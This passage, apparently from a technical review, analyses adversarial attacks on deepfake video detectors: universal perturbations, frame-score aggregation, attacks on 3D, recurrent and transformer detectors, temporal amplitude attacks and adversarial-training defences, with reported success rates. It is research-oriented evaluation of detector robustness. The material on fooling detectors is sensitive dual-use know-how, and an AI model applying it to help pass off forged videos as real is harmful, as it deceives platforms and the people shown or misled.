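Four detectors are too few to separate the effects of network design, training data and preprocessing. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses 60 detectors, built by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five selections of training data. This gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack, including pairs that differ in only one respect.

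The universal perturbation is a single pattern for each target label. The attacker resizes it to fit the face and adds it to every frame of any video, so someone with no knowledge of machine learning could use someone else's pattern. Neekhara and colleagues trained each pattern on 100 separate videos. But the budget was 40/255, more than ten times the average change in the transfer attack. They describe patterns below 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, as fairly imperceptible. That is probably too generous, because Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed changes of 8 steps in still photographs.

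### How combining frame scores changes the task

Whether an attack on individual frames fools a detector on the whole video depends on how the detector combines its frame scores. Suppose each attacked frame independently passes as real with probability 0.6, close to XceptionNet's rate after MJPEG. If the detector takes a majority vote over 15 frames, the attacker needs at least 8 to pass, which happens 79% of the time. With 101 frames, the attacker's chance rises to about 98%. If each frame passes with probability 0.4 instead, adding frames helps the detector, and the attacker's chance falls from 21% with 15 frames to about 2% with 101.

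Frames from one video are not independent, because they show the same face in nearly the same light. In the extreme case, an attack flips the detector's verdict on every frame in 60% of videos and on none in the rest, so its success rate per video is 60% no matter how many frames the detector combines. Converting a success rate per frame into a rate per video therefore requires knowing how the failures cluster.

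If a detector averages its frame scores, the attacker can also make up for frames whose scores are hard to lower by lowering the others further. Suppose that after the attack, four of ten frames have a "fake" score of 0.05 and six have a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, a majority vote would call the video fake, but a detector that averages would call it real because the mean score is 0.38.

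A detector could instead flag a video if any frame looks fake. Even if 98.23% of frames pass, the chance that all 300 in a ten-second clip pass is about 0.5%, again assuming independence. But under the same assumption, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine frames would wrongly flag 95% of genuine clips.

### A network that reads seven frames

Hussain and colleagues also attacked the 3D network from the challenge's third-placed entry, which takes seven face crops spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. They backpropagated through the whole network to all seven frames and tested on 200 fake videos from the challenge's public validation set. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs labelled "real".

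| Attack | Mean ℓ∞ change | Uncompressed | After MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.037 | 100 | 77.67 |
| White-box, with transformations | 0.059 | 100 | 100 |
| Query | 0.061 | 87.99 | 24.43 |
| Query, with transformations | 0.062 | 88.21 | 51.02 |

The white-box attack still worked every time, but the mean change was about nine times the 0.004 needed for XceptionNet. Compression weakened the query attack much more than it had on the frame-level detectors. Even its 24.43% success rate overstates the attack's effect, because it includes the 8.26% of seven-frame sequences that the network already missed without an attack.

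The difference can't be attributed to the network's use of time alone, because the videos also came from a different dataset and the network was a 3D version of EfficientNet, not XceptionNet. Neekhara and colleagues provide a closer comparison. One of their targets was a frame-level EfficientNet from the same third-placed team, attacked using videos from the same challenge, and the mean change was 0.013. This reduces the gap from about nine times to about three, although the two experiments also had different stopping rules and the second included real videos.

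### Recurrent detectors

A seven-frame network covers less than half a second. In *Evaluating Robustness of Sequence-based Deepfake Detector Models by Adversarial Perturbation*, Shahriyar and Wright (2022) argued that such a network learns only local patterns in time, whereas a recurrent network can use patterns across a whole video. They tested two detectors that pass image features from each frame to an LSTM. The table gives the average percentage of a video's frames that passed as real. In the transfer attacks, they made the perturbation using one detector and applied it to the other.

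| Target | Fast gradient sign, white-box | Carlini and Wagner, white-box | Fast gradient sign, transfer | Carlini and Wagner, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM | 72.31 | 99.72 | 21.73 | 63.82 |
| FacenetLSTM | 68.23 | 98.83 | 33.89 | 67.14 |

The LSTM's longer memory gave almost no protection against the stronger white-box attack, even though it attacked each frame separately. An attack that optimised the frames together might need to change fewer of them, as Wei and colleagues' attack on action videos did.

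These detectors were not especially strong, with accuracies of 81.3% and 84.5% on clean FaceForensics++ videos. FacenetLSTM's developers had reported 93.71%. Shahriyar and Wright did not test compression, so their results don't show whether the attacks would still work on videos compressed during upload.

### Networks that ignore time

A detector may receive several frames without using the relation between them. *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2021) reports that an ordinary 3D network separates real from fake videos using flaws within frames, not inconsistencies between them. If so, an attacker can fool it by hiding the same flaws a frame-level detector would use.

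The paper's own detector, FTCN, is designed to prevent this. Each of its convolutional filters covers a single pixel position across several frames, so it compares that point only with itself at other times. A transformer then combines the results over a longer stretch of video. FTCN was meant to recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators, which is a different problem from resisting an attacker who can change the pixels.

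### Attacking the pattern of change

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, tested FTCN and eight other detectors designed to use temporal cues. Their attacks alter how the face's brightness varies over time. The brightness of a small patch over 16 frames can be written as a sum of waves, from slow drifts to rapid flicker. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the timing of its peaks). The attacks change the amplitudes but not the phases.

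Suppose a patch has brightness 100, 104, 100 and 104 in four successive frames. This is a steady level of 102 plus a rapid wave with an amplitude of 2. Halving the amplitude gives 101, 103, 101 and 103, which weakens the flicker but leaves the peaks in the same frames.

Weakening a narrow range of wave frequencies lowered the AUC on FaceForensics++ by up to 41.2% for recurrent detectors, 36.8% for convolutional ones and 30.6% for transformers. Gu and colleagues then tested the detectors on six other video collections. The table gives the average AUC for four of the nine earlier detectors and for SpInShield, the team's own detector. "Platform" means uploading the video to YouTube or TikTok and downloading it again. "Heavy codec" means repeated compression, noise removal and a temporary drop from 25 to 10 frames a second. "Random noise" alters the wave amplitudes at random, and "adaptive" optimises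 the amplitudes for each video using the detector's weights.

| Detector | Clean | Platform | Heavy codec | Random noise | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN (convolutional) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| SLF (recurrent) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| FakeSTormer (transformer) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DFD-FCG (convolutional) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
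| SpInShield (transformer) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The random-noise column is the most striking for the earlier detectors, because that attack uses no gradients and no knowledge of the detector. But it may be hard to carry out in practice. Gu and colleagues applied the changes directly to each detector's prepared face crops, without rounding pixel values to whole numbers. The image quality they report implies a typical change of about half the smallest step an image file can store. Saving the video would disturb a change that small, and compression would disturb it further. The codec tests used videos without the attack, so they don't show whether it would survive compression.

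SpInShield's lead comes from a form of adversarial training. A small network generates amplitude changes that fool the current version of the detector, and the detector learns to give the same answer with and without them. When the team replaced this generator with random changes of similar strength from a fixed distribution, the average AUC under the non-adaptive attacks fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Training against attacks on the current weights helped, as it does with image classifiers.

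The test attacks favour SpInShield because they belong to the same broad family as the changes used in training. Its lead over the best earlier detector was more than 19 percentage points under every non-adaptive attack, but less than 7 under the adaptive one. An AUC of 0.66 is better than guessing but too low for a platform to rely on.

Gu and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on the pixels of two detectors. With a budget of 4/255, DFD-FCG's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.57 and SpInShield's from 0.93 to 0.65. Those scores are surprisingly high for a white-box attack. Carlini and Farid had reduced an image detector's AUC to 0.0005 with changes a quarter as large, and DFD-FCG had no defence against such attacks. Either the video detectors are much more robust or the attack was weak. A second attack with a different loss would help to decide between these explanations.

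### Whether temporal cues made detectors more robust

Temporal cues have made some attacks harder, but no experiment has shown that they stop an attacker who has the detector's weights. The 3D network took larger changes to fool and resisted the compressed query attack, but the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the recurrent detectors almost every time. Gu and colleagues showed that the cues can also be a weakness, since a change in flicker that hardly affects any single frame can mislead a detector that relies on flicker.

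Their attack tables don't include frame-level detectors, so they can't show whether those are safer than sequence-based ones. Musso (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations*, compared both kinds at equal visible distortion. Detectors built on 2D convolutional networks failed under every attack, 3D networks held up slightly better, and transformers resisted all but the most aggressive attacks. Combining information from more frames also helped, and frozen image encoders, whose pretrained weights stay fixed, made the transformers more stable. The abstract ranks the designs without giving success rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown, and a transformer's robustness may come from something other than its use of time.

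Projected gradient descent was highly effective even against detectors that added optical flow. Musso found flow features more stable than colour when considering them separately, but a real detector computes the flow from the frames it receives, so perturbing the frames also corrupted the flow.
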